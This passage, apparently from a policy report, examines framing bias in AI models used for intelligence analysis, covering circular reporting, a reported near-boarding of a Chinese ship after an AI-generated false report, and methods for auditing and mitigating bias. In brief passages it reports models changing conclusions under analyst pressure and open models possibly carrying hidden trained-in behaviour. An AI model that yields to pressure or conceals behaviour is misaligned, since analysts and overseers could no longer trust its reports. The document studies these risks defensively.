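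Each step in this chain is ordinary office work, which makes the error hard to notice. The documents are worded differently, so software that looks for identical copies won't match them. Intelligence services also conceal their sources, even from allies, so a recipient often can't see that two reports have the same origin. The officer who began the chain may also welcome the apparent support for Monday's reading.

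Circular reporting can happen without AI, and the KGB's RYAN programme came close to it when headquarters received the alarming reports it had asked for. A model can speed up the process by searching an archive and rewriting a report in seconds. It may also remove the clumsy repeated phrases that would have shown an experienced reader that two reports had the same source.

The danger is greatest for the people furthest from the original evidence. A president who reads one paragraph about Country A will not normally see the image, the prompt or the model's answer. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that adding AI to the systems around nuclear decisions may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. It recommends that nuclear-armed states examine the conventional platforms and sensors that feed those decisions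 as well as the nuclear command systems.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode.

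An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's story by the Israeli news site Ynet, says the intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

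The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated the report as accurate and began planning to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

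Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only at that point, and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

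CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The two kinds may differ little. In *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, Ornedo (2026) quotes a former senior official who called the government's internal tools "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". A defense official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

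The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relies on CNN for what happened, as do the articles by Ynet, Schuler and The Maritime Executive. Even dozens of such retellings would not make the story better supported. A reader who counted these articles as separate confirmations would make the same mistake that the duty officer made with the three documents.

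Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, Democratic senators with senior positions on committees that oversee defense or intelligence, later asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their request is not independent confirmation either. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter cited public accounts of the incident and called the cause a "potential" hallucination. The senators also raised a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data, and asked whether other serious targeting failures had gone undisclosed.

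If CNN's account is right, the incident shows how a chatbot's error can reach an operation before anyone checks the underlying intelligence. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that different parts of the government use different tools with no single standard for verifying AI output.

The incident does not show that framing caused the error, because nobody has published the analyst's question, the manifest or the chatbot's answer. The analyst may have asked a leading question about nuclear components, or the chatbot may have treated an ambiguous item as more suspicious because the ship was Chinese. The chatbot may equally have confused two part numbers, an error it would also have made with a French ship. Most accounts treat the incident as a hallucination, which fits the available facts at least as well as framing does.

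Press coverage of the incident does show framing. Ornedo's headline in The Daily Beast, an American news site, blames the defense secretary's AI strategy. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published by China's state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese academic on the risk of putting speed before verification and presents cooperation between the two countries as the remedy. Both articles draw on the same CNN story but point readers to different causes and solutions.

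Officials stopped the boarding because they could check the report's claim about the cargo against the underlying intelligence and reject it. That check would not catch the skewed 72 percent estimate in the missile example, because the satellite image does show that the unit left its barracks.

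## How to test an adviser for framing bias

No document gives the true chance of an attack, so anyone who tests a model for framing bias must decide what to compare its answers with. Requiring the same answer for every country can lead a tester to mistake accurate judgments for bias. If Country A has invaded two neighbours in ten years and Country C has invaded nobody, a model that expects an attack from A and an exercise from C may be right about both.

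Most research on bias in machine learning compares a model's answers with an ideal world in which every group gets equal treatment, because people have a moral claim to it. Choi and colleagues instead compare the model's picture of a country with the country's actual conduct. They argue that this comparison suits international relations better because states behave differently. But it requires a fair measure of each state's conduct, and the ranking Choi and colleagues produced from United Nations votes depended heavily on the formula they chose.

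### Three possible standards

Equal treatment of identical facts is the easiest standard to apply, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. It works best when a country's record is irrelevant. Whether shelling a hospital meets the legal definition of a war crime doesn't depend on which country did it, and neither should the choice between "moved" and "massed" to describe the same two brigades. The standard works less well for estimates of the chance of an attack, because changing the country also changes the history that the estimate should take into account.

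A tester can also compare the model with a panel of experts. Suppose 20 specialists read the file on Country A's missile unit and put the chance of an attack between 10 and 45 percent. A model estimate of 40 percent would be within the range of informed opinion, but an estimate of 72 percent would need a good explanation. The panel has to be varied, because a model could match 20 analysts from Country B's defense ministry by sharing their assumptions. A panel of Israeli military analysts in early October 1973 would have given a low score to a model that correctly predicted war.

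Expert panels are also expensive, and their members may never agree. Scale AI, which built the foreign policy benchmark with CSIS, says the benchmark measures models' tendencies because such questions often have no single correct answer.

Of the three standards, accuracy against later events matters most to an agency but takes the longest to apply. It can also take precedence over the other two. For example, a model treats two countries unequally if it gives Country A a 30 percent chance of attacking and Country C a 5 percent chance on the same facts. But if A then attacks in about 30 percent of such cases and C in about 5 percent, the unequal treatment was correct.

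### Changing one thing at a time

In a country-swap test, the tester asks about the same events twice, exchanging the countries' names the second time. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) ran a large test of this kind on seven open models. The team wrote 61 scenarios with help from researchers in international law, each with one country as aggressor and another as target, and then reversed the roles. The places had invented names such as "Eastville", and the events were set in the future so they could not match anything in the training text. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, and argue for each side. The full test had 5,600 pairs of prompts.

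Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the differences within each pair of answers, such as loaded language or a different assignment of responsibility, for a total of 0 to 15 points. Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers also tested invented countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

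The researchers also reworded the opening sentence of some prompts without swapping the countries. The rewording alone changed the answers considerably, and swapping the countries added another 1.24 points. A tester who skips this control will count ordinary inconsistency as national bias.

The judge may itself be biased toward some countries, so Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from it in some pairs, repeated the scoring with a second judge, and had two people score 50 pairs. Some models often refused a task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. This is also unequal treatment, but it needs to be handled separately because an analyst will notice a refusal far more easily than a loaded verb.

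Asking opposite questions can expose a model whose answers follow the question's wording. Bladon and Bent did this by asking which country had acted more justifiably and which less. For an intention assessment, the tester could ask in separate conversations for the chance that Country A is preparing an attack and the chance that it is only holding an exercise. If the model answers 60 and 70 percent, at least one answer is wrong, because the two can't add up to more than 100. A choice between two rival accounts doesn't show whether the model is biased toward one or against the other. Salnikov and colleagues also tested models by showing them one country's position at a time and asking whether it was correct.

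Replacing a country's name with an invented one removes its history from the question, provided that the new name doesn't suggest a nationality. Bladon and Bent used four names meant to suggest none, including Terluna and Voskara, alongside names that sounded Chinese or English. A tester can then add the history back explicitly. Suppose the model gives Country A, a real country, a 56 percent chance of attacking and gives Voskara 25 percent on the same facts. The tester adds that Voskara, like Country A, has invaded two neighbours in ten years, and Voskara's figure rises to 35 percent. The stated record accounts for 10 points of the 31-point gap. The other 21 come from something else the model associates with Country A, which could be prejudice or relevant history that the tester left out.

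Asking the same question in several languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, shows whether the answer depends on the language. Translation may strengthen or soften a phrase, so the tester should also compare the answers to two independent translations into the same language. If those answers differ as much as the Russian and Ukrainian ones do, the tester has found sensitivity to wording rather than a national lean.

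Removing one piece of evidence shows how much weight the model gives it. Suppose the model puts the chance of an attack by Country A at 40 percent with the missile unit's move in the file and 10 percent without it. For Country C, the figures are 25 and 10 percent. The move has multiplied the odds by six for A and by three for C:

A: (40/60) ÷ (10/90) = 6

C: (25/75) ÷ (10/90) = 3

A's past wars could justify a higher starting figure, but the starting figures here are equal. To justify the extra weight, someone would need evidence that A's missile units leave their barracks less often for exercises, or more often before attacks, than C's do. The same method can reveal evidence that the model ignores. If the tester deletes the fact that A has called up no reservists and the estimate stays the same, the model probably gave that fact no weight. The tester should also delete an irrelevant sentence,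 to check whether shortening the file is enough to change the answer.

These methods mostly produce numbers or verdicts, but analysts often want prose. Choi and colleagues tried to measure framing in short texts. A model wrote ten neutral headlines about each failed Security Council draft, then two more sets, one portraying a country as supportive and the other portraying it as opposed. Software measured which of these two sets the neutral headlines were closer to in meaning. The problem with this method is that an accurate headline about a Russian veto will resemble one that stresses Russia's opposition.

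### A worked audit

Suppose a tester writes 200 descriptions of troop movements and gives each to the model twice, once with Country A moving its troops and once with Country B. Each time, the tester asks the model whether the movement shows hostile intent. Each number in the table is a count of pairs.

| | Hostile when B moves | Not hostile when B moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile when A moves | 60 | 40 |
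| Not hostile when A moves | 12 | 88 |

The model labels 100 of A's movements (50 percent) and 72 of B's (36 percent) as showing hostile intent. The difference of 14 percentage points comes entirely from the 52 pairs in which the name changed the verdict, since the other 148 add equally to both countries' totals.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, asks whether those 52 pairs are split too unevenly to be chance:

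(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 784 / 52 ≈ 15.1

If the names made no systematic difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in 20, and a value of 15 or more about once in 10,000. The 14-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

That calculation assumes 200 independent pairs. Testers often produce large numbers of pairs by rewording a few scenarios, which can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If the 200 pairs were really 50 scenarios in four wordings each, and the model gave the same verdicts for all four wordings, the split would be 10 scenarios against 3. The statistic would then be 49/13, or about 3.8, just short of the usual threshold. Abboud and colleagues addressed this by calculating their margins of error from whole scenarios instead of individual pairs.

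Even a sound result doesn't show which of the model's answers are wrong. The model may overestimate the threat from A or underestimate the threat from B. It may also be right about both, if A's record makes the same movement more ominous. An even split wouldn't prove that the model is safe either. A model that labeled every troop movement hostile would get a perfect score of zero on this test but be useless for warning.

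The result also applies only to these two countries, these descriptions and this version of the model. It can't show whether pre-training or post-training caused the lean, or whether an analyst would have accepted the answers.

### Scoring forecasts

To find out whether the suspicion is justified, the tester has to compare probabilities with events. The Brier score, the average squared error used earlier for the Canadian analysts, is one way to do this. Suppose a model gives Country A a 30 percent chance of attacking in each of 20 crises, and A attacks in two of them. The model's score is:

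(2 × 0.7² + 18 × 0.3²) / 20 = 0.13

Someone who said 10 percent every time would have scored 0.09. The Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so the tester should also compare the average forecast with how often the event happened, separately for each country. Here the model's average forecast for Country A was 20 percentage points too high.

The score is easy to misread when events are rare. A model that gave a zero chance of attack every time would have scored 0.10, better than the model that gave 30 percent, but it would have missed both wars. Related questions can also distort the score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can guess the winner of an election and answer dozens of related questions as if the guess were certain. If the guess is right, the model will beat a careful forecaster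 on all of them. Similarly, a hundred questions about one war provide much less evidence than a hundred independent questions.

An agency also needs its own analysts' scores for comparison, but forecasts expressed in words are difficult to score. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared American intelligence reports with an internal market in which officials bet on events. Five analysts who had not written the reports had to infer probabilities from the wording. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than the inferred ones. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputed the conclusion that the market was more accurate. If the analysts and the model both gave numerical probabilities in advance, nobody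 would have to infer them from the wording.

### Why past crises make poor tests

Testing the model on past crises is the quickest way to collect forecasts, but its training data includes the outcomes. For example, it includes what the Egyptian troops on the Suez Canal did in October 1973. Changing the names may not stop the model from identifying that crisis, because few others combine a canal, bridging equipment and the hurried departure of Soviet families.

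Even a faint memory of an event's outcome is enough to make a model's forecasting score unreliable. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate the effect when memory moves a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given a 20 percent chance to a war that did break out. Its squared error would be 0.8², or 0.64. If memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60 percent, the error falls to 0.4², or 0.16. This reduction is 75 percent of what the model would gain from knowing the outcome. The reduction is largest for events that surprised forecasters and then received heavy coverage, which describes most famous intelligence failures.

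Testers commonly look for memorised answers by checking whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. A model knows more about the world near its cutoff, so its scores decline as its knowledge goes out of date, whether or not it has memorised answers. Testers can separate the two effects better by comparing the model with a second one that could not have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way.

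Published cutoff dates are not exact. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then gave the date of a summit on 15 November. It may have guessed the date, since reports of a possible visit had appeared in October.

Search tools can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. The choice of questions can reveal the answers too. One benchmark of questions settled by January 2024 included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have been settled that early only if the answer was "yes".

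A model can't answer from memory if the data are invented. *Intelligence Without Integrity* used data sets that the researchers had built around a known answer. Testers could do the same with crises by setting how often an invented state moves its missiles before an attack and how often before an exercise, so that they know the correct probability in each case. This would test the model's reasoning, but not its assumptions about a real country.

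Paleka and colleagues call testing on unresolved questions the gold standard. The outcome of a crisis that hasn't ended can't be in the model's training data. The tester records the model's forecasts, its exact version, the prompt and any documents it retrieved, then waits for the outcome. But that may take months or years, by which time the agency may have replaced the model. Wars are also rare enough that one country may supply only a handful of useful questions.

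Later events also don't reveal intentions directly. Country A may plan an attack and call it off when Country B puts its troops on alert. A model that warned of the attack will then look wrong, even though its warning may have prevented a war. Testers can reduce this problem by also asking about steps that would come sooner and be easier to see, such as whether A will call up its reservists within two weeks.

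### Testing the whole system

An agency uses a model together with standing instructions, a search tool, an archive and a human operator, each of which can add or remove a slant. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, recommend breaking the work into limited tasks and specifying for each one what the system produces, what the human does, and how to score the result. For spotting signs of escalation, their criteria include well-calibrated probabilities, control of false alarms, and preservation of caveats.

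To find where a slant enters, a tester could build an archive about an invented crisis and plant one inconvenient document in it, such as a report that Country A's reservists are still at work. The tester can check the software's records to see whether the search tool retrieved the report, then check whether the summary mentions the reservists and whether the analyst takes them into account. If the report never reached the model, retraining the model won't help. Repeating the test with the countries' names swapped throughout the archive would show whether the system loses such reports more often for one country.

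The test should also include users who push for a particular answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models with and without this pressure. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure. An agency that chose the most accurate model could therefore end up with one that is unusually easy for a determined analyst to sway.

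Pozniak and Sania also recommend comparing people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. Suppose analysts working alone lean 10 points against Country A in a country-swap test, and the model leans 14. If the analysts lean 6 points when they use the model, working together reduces the bias. If they lean 20, the model is reinforcing the analysts' bias, which a test of the model alone would miss.

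The most complete published test of an analyst's workflow is *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models on cybersecurity threat analysts' work, from sorting articles through deeper searches to drafting a report. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the models were adequate at sorting 488 articles but got worse at each later stage. At the drafting stage, none reached a standard that analysts would accept for complex attribution, which means working out who was behind an attack. A test limited to sorting would have missed this decline. *CyberThreat-Eval* didn't examine whether the models blamed some countries too readily.

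### What official programmes have published

Agencies have little public research to build on. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 publications from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven of the 12 used stand-ins for real foreign policy, such as the board game Diplomacy. Governments and their suppliers may have classified tests, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge, so the public record could understate what agencies know.

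BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. The draft call for proposals, IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), put bias first among four topics. It asked for ways to detect ideological and cultural biases that could mislead a user, identify analysts' own blind spots, and generate the perspectives they were missing. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) compared the intended product to an antivirus scan.

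The programme's description no longer includes the bias topic, though it did when Hansen, a reporter for the technology news site MeriTalk, covered a speech by IARPA's director at a 2024 conference. The current description, IARPA's *BENGAL*, gives the programme two years from 2026 and lists three topics: hallucinations, the protection of sensitive information, and work with poisoned sources. The work on poisoned sources includes extracting reliable information from biased sources, but not detecting bias in the model itself. Five organisations, including IBM and Columbia University, are doing the research, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is testing the results. *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026) describes a Columbia-led project that concentrates on hallucinations. IARPA does not appear to have published any BENGAL results on how models judge rival states.

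In January 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced two "bias bounties", which pay the public to find bias in AI systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Inside Defense reported that the first ran from 29 January to 27 February. It covered open-source chatbots, and participants needed no coding experience, according to MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty*. The Pentagon said the results might inform its policies, but it does not appear to have published detailed findings.

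The same office later organised a crowdsourced red-teaming exercise, in which many people searched for a system's failures. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on two medical tasks and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025). Officials said some biases concerned demographics but gave few details and withheld the models' names.

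An intelligence agency could copy much of this design, since it used fictional cases and participants who knew the work. But the 800 findings don't show how often the models fail, because participants were looking for failures and the published figures don't include the number of attempts. Red-teaming is good for discovering kinds of error nobody had thought of, but measuring how common they are requires a controlled test such as a country swap.

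Other recent work for intelligence users has measured different skills. *Testing Time* (2025), from NSPDI, a national security research group at the University of Virginia, tested 13 models on describing how data change over time, a skill an analyst needs when reconstructing the order of a mobilisation. Language-only models did worst, and giving models more time to reason often made their judgments less reliable. The test didn't compare countries.

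American analysts have written standards that a test could use. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires objectivity, independence from political considerations, and sources that a reader can trace. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks researchers how to verify that a language model meets these standards.

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors found that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department.

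## Ways to reduce the effect, and what they cost

The most direct way to remove framing bias is to change the model, but few foreign or defense ministries can do this themselves because they buy models that companies have already trained. A ministry can ask its supplier for changes, adapt an open model on its own computers, or leave the model alone and change how analysts use it.

### Changing the training text

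A developer can add sources to a corpus, remove some, or change how often the training program sees each one. The invented archive about Country A's exercises shows how hard this is even for someone who knows the right answer. It contained 1,080 sentences that described an exercise as hostile and 270 that described one as routine. To bring the hostile share down from 80 percent to the true 10 percent, the developer would have to show the model every sentence about a quiet exercise 36 times:

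1,080 / (1,080 + 36 × 270) = 0.10

Olmo 3's developers repeated their highest-rated pages no more than seven times. The same limit here would lower the hostile share only to 36 percent. Deleting text would also work, but the developer would have to discard 1,050 of the 1,080 sentences about the attacks. Those sentences may contain details that would help an analyst recognise the next attack.

Adding text in more languages can make a model do worse on English and Chinese tests if the added text is of lower quality. Russian text added for breadth may also include state propaganda. TildeOpen's developers filtered out such text, but an analyst who wants to know how the Russian government describes its own troop movements needs a model trained on those descriptions.

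### Changing post-training

Post-training needs far less text, and Bladon and Bent's comparison suggests that it can shift a model's lean substantially. A developer could write pairs of examples that differ only in the countries' names and reward the model for treating both alike. This suits legal questions and word choice, but a model trained this way on forecasts might learn to ignore relevant differences between countries, such as one having invaded two neighbours.

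Rewarding answers that sound balanced can also distort an estimate. In the example of Country A's missile unit, the correct chance of an attack was 25 percent. A model that has learned to describe the evidence as evenly divided would estimate it at 50 percent, which is double the correct figure and right at the threshold for Country B to call up its reservists.

A model may also be biased even if its short answers are neutral. The Chinese model GLM was almost neutral between China and other countries when it answered at once, but leaned strongly against China when researchers asked it to give its reasons first. A developer who corrects only short answers could therefore leave the bias in longer ones, which analysts read more often. No published experiment appears to show that changing post-training made a model more accurate about a real rival's intentions.

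### Asking better questions

An analyst can reword a question immediately, without anyone's permission. Salnikov and colleagues found that simply telling a model to be unbiased does little, so the instructions need to be more specific. The duty officer could replace "Why is Country A preparing to attack?" with "What could explain the missile unit's move?" This takes no extra effort and removes the false assumption, but it doesn't affect any slant in the documents the model retrieves.

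The officer could also require at least four explanations, including one in which Country A is afraid of Country B, and ask which fact fits each explanation worst. This can turn up an explanation that nobody had thought of, which checking the arithmetic can't do. But a model asked for four explanations will supply four even if only two are plausible. If an analyst gives every explanation on a list the same probability, the estimated chance of an attack falls from 50 to 20 percent when the list grows from two to five. The analyst still has to decide how likely each explanation was before the missile unit moved.

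Asking the same question in several languages can show that an answer is unstable, but it takes longer, and a question in Russian may bring in more Russian state media. An analyst can avoid the second problem by giving the model the same documents each time and changing only the language of the question.

Requiring a named source for every claim makes an answer easier to check. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay on the national security news site The Cipher Brief by people who build such systems, proposes attaching a record to each piece of information. The record would list the source, the software step that found it and every decision an analyst made about it. With this record, the duty officer who found three documents about the missile unit on Friday could have traced all three to Monday's answer. However, allied services often conceal their sources, so the record might go back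 only as far as the service that shared the information.

Citations also can't show what a summary left out. A model may cite a real report but give a wrong explanation of why it mattered. The Cipher Brief's essay warns that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion, and so leaves judgments to people.

### Comparing models from different countries

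If an American, a French and a Chinese model disagree about Country A, the analyst knows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because the models may have learned from much of the same text. Suppose two models each misjudge Country A's troop movements 40 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 16 percent of the time and both are right 36 percent of the time. An answer on which they agree is then wrong 31 percent of the time:

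0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 0.31

Now suppose that shared training text makes both models wrong 35 percent of the time and both right 55 percent of the time. Each model still has a 40 percent error rate, but when they agree, their answer is wrong 39 percent of the time. Agreement from the second model therefore adds confidence in the answer while barely reducing the chance that it is wrong.

Using a model from another country doesn't guarantee a different framing. The Russian model GigaChat usually favored the American account of disputes with the Soviet Union, and the Chinese model Yi leaned slightly against China overall. An agency would have to choose its models by testing how often they make the same mistakes as one another.

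Security rules limit the choice further. The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) argues that Chinese open models amount to the largest influence operation in history, one that the rest of the world will download for itself. The article is by a Vanderbilt University team that studied internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state. It is an opinion piece that makes a prediction, and Bladon and Bent's results suggest that Chinese models are less uniform than it implies, since only one of the four they tested clearly favoured China.

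The objection is strongest when analysts use a Chinese model as an ordinary assistant and forget where it came from. If they consult it only for comparison, its Chinese lean could help reveal an interpretation that American models leave out. An agency can run an open model on its own isolated computers, so the model's maker never sees the questions. The model could still have hidden behaviour that its maker trained into it, and security officers may reasonably refuse to take that risk.

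Commercial disputes can also narrow the choice of suppliers, as Claude's absence from the Pentagon's main portal shows. An agency that relies on comparing suppliers can lose part of its safeguard for reasons unrelated to bias.

### Writing down a judgment first

An analyst who records an estimate before opening the model's answer can measure how much the answer changes it. Suppose that over 50 assessments, a duty officer's estimates of the likelihood of an attack rise by an average of 12 points after the officer reads the model's answers about Country A, but by only 2 points for other countries. These records show that the model is influencing the officer's view of Country A in particular. Comparing the estimates with later events can then show whether the changes made them more or less accurate.

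The Cipher Brief's essay recommends preserving each judgment as the analyst made it and scoring it once the outcome is known, so that nobody can soften it in hindsight. The essay notes that this measures accuracy but does not by itself improve it. Its claim that such measurement is possible "for the first time in history" is overstated, because Mandel and Barnes scored Canadian forecasts dating back to 2005 without any such system. AI may make the records easier to keep, but the essay concedes that its method has yet to be demonstrated over a long period.

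Recording a first estimate doesn't prevent automation bias. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment all gave an answer before they saw the advice, and many still changed it. The method can also make analysts cling to a first impression they formed when they knew the least. A duty officer who spent five minutes on an estimate for each of 40 summaries would need more than three hours, so most offices could do this only for their most important judgments.

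### Structured analytic techniques

Intelligence services already have procedures for reducing analysts' biases, and applying them to a model's answers seems an obvious step. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer designed to counter people's habit of seeking evidence for what they already believe.

The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks how well each piece fits each hypothesis. Country A's bridging equipment fits both an attack and an exercise, so the analyst can set it aside when choosing between them. The lack of a reservist call-up fits an exercise better. The analyst chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, checks whether the conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption, and lists future signs that would confirm or contradict it.

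Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A random half were trained in ACH for half a day and told to use it. The other half could work however they liked. All had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as a language, was among its members.

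The puzzle had a correct answer, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule by combining the tribes' sizes with the evidence. The largest tribe, the Dengo, made up 45 percent of the population, and the Conda made up 30 percent. Given all the evidence, the man had a 46 percent chance of being Conda and a 31 percent chance of being Dengo.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
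| Considered how well each item separated the hypotheses | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

The analysts who used ACH were more thorough in several ways but hardly more accurate. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. The figure of 100 percent covers only the 16 untrained analysts whose scoring Dhami and colleagues could follow. Only a fifth of the trained group followed the instruction to judge the hypotheses solely by the evidence against them. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which Dhami and colleagues think was sensible because it used more of the information.

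The neglect of the tribes' sizes is the most worrying result for intention assessments. ACH has no step for considering the odds before the evidence arrives. In the missile example, those odds were one to nine, and the unit's move raised the chance of an attack to 25 percent. An analyst who ignored the starting odds and treated the two explanations as equally likely would reach 75 percent. The model's slanted starting figure led to a smaller error, with a result of 56 percent.

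Ignoring the starting odds would treat all countries alike and remove a prejudice about Country A that came from the model's training text. But it would also discard everything an analyst can legitimately learn from Country A's past behaviour.

Fifty people are too few to settle whether ACH works. The 3-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 27 points, so ACH could have improved or reduced accuracy considerably. The participants were also fairly new to the job, averaging 14 months' experience. They had no long-held beliefs about the invented tribes to overcome, unlike Israeli analysts in 1973, who were attached to their theory about Egypt. Dhami and colleagues reply that real cases are harder than their puzzle, and they see no reason ACH would help with those if it doesn't help with an easy one.

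In an experiment by Lehner and colleagues with 24 people, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced bias among participants with no analytic experience but not among those who had some. The technique may still help, but an agency has little reason to assume that it will remove a slant that a model has introduced.

A model could fill in the table more consistently than analysts do. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence. Across both groups, four of the five who scored consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who did not. But a model that underestimates how often Country A's missiles leave their barracks for exercises will repeat that mistake every time it fills in the table.

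Dhami and colleagues suggest alternatives with better evidence. One is to ask people how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. In a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, this made people less likely to dismiss evidence against their views. Another is a video game that shows players their own biases and lets them practise avoiding them. Its effects lasted at least two months. These methods were meant to correct bias in people's own beliefs, and it is uncertain how well they would work against a slant in a machine's summary.

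### Disclosure, dissent and audits

Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University believes that individual analysts can't solve the problem alone. She argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026, that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data, but generative AI also affects how they define a problem and which options they consider. Their role then changes from interpreting the evidence to judging a machine's interpretation of it.

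Pfaff makes five recommendations. Reports should separate AI's contributions from people's and describe the prompts. Agencies should require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured analytic techniques. They should use several models alongside human judgment, train analysts to recognise AI's limitations, and keep logs so they can investigate mistaken threat assessments.

A label disclosing the AI's role might have prompted someone to check the Chinese ship's cargo manifest earlier. According to CNN, officials learned of that role only after the military had begun preparing to board. But if AI co-workers become part of every analytic platform, nearly every report will carry the label and readers will stop noticing it. A note identifying which judgment came from a model, and which documents it was based on, would be more useful. Even that may help a reviewer who can reopen the evidence more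 than a minister who can't, since general warnings about AI errors did not stop slanted writing assistants from shifting people's views.

Martin's article in the September 2026 issue helps explain why disclosure matters. It describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret what they cannot see themselves. An analyst who uses a model for part of the interpretation delegates that part a second time, and the decision-maker may not know this has happened.

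Dissent takes staff time, and dissenters need a way to bypass their superiors, which Benjamin Siman-Tov lacked in 1973. Anyone assigned to challenge a model's draft should probably start from the original reports, because the draft may already have narrowed the choices. Pfaff's recommendation of structured techniques is weaker, given the results of the British experiment.

Audit logs create a security risk, because a record of every question analysts ask about Country A would show a foreign spy what the analysts' government doesn't know. Investigations that begin only after a failure could also miss a gradual change in how analysts work. *Judgment Under Tempo*, another of the September articles, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and easily readable work can make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson, the senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence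 who wrote it, notes that these pressures rarely produce an immediate error. Auditors would therefore need to examine some assessments that seemed to go well.

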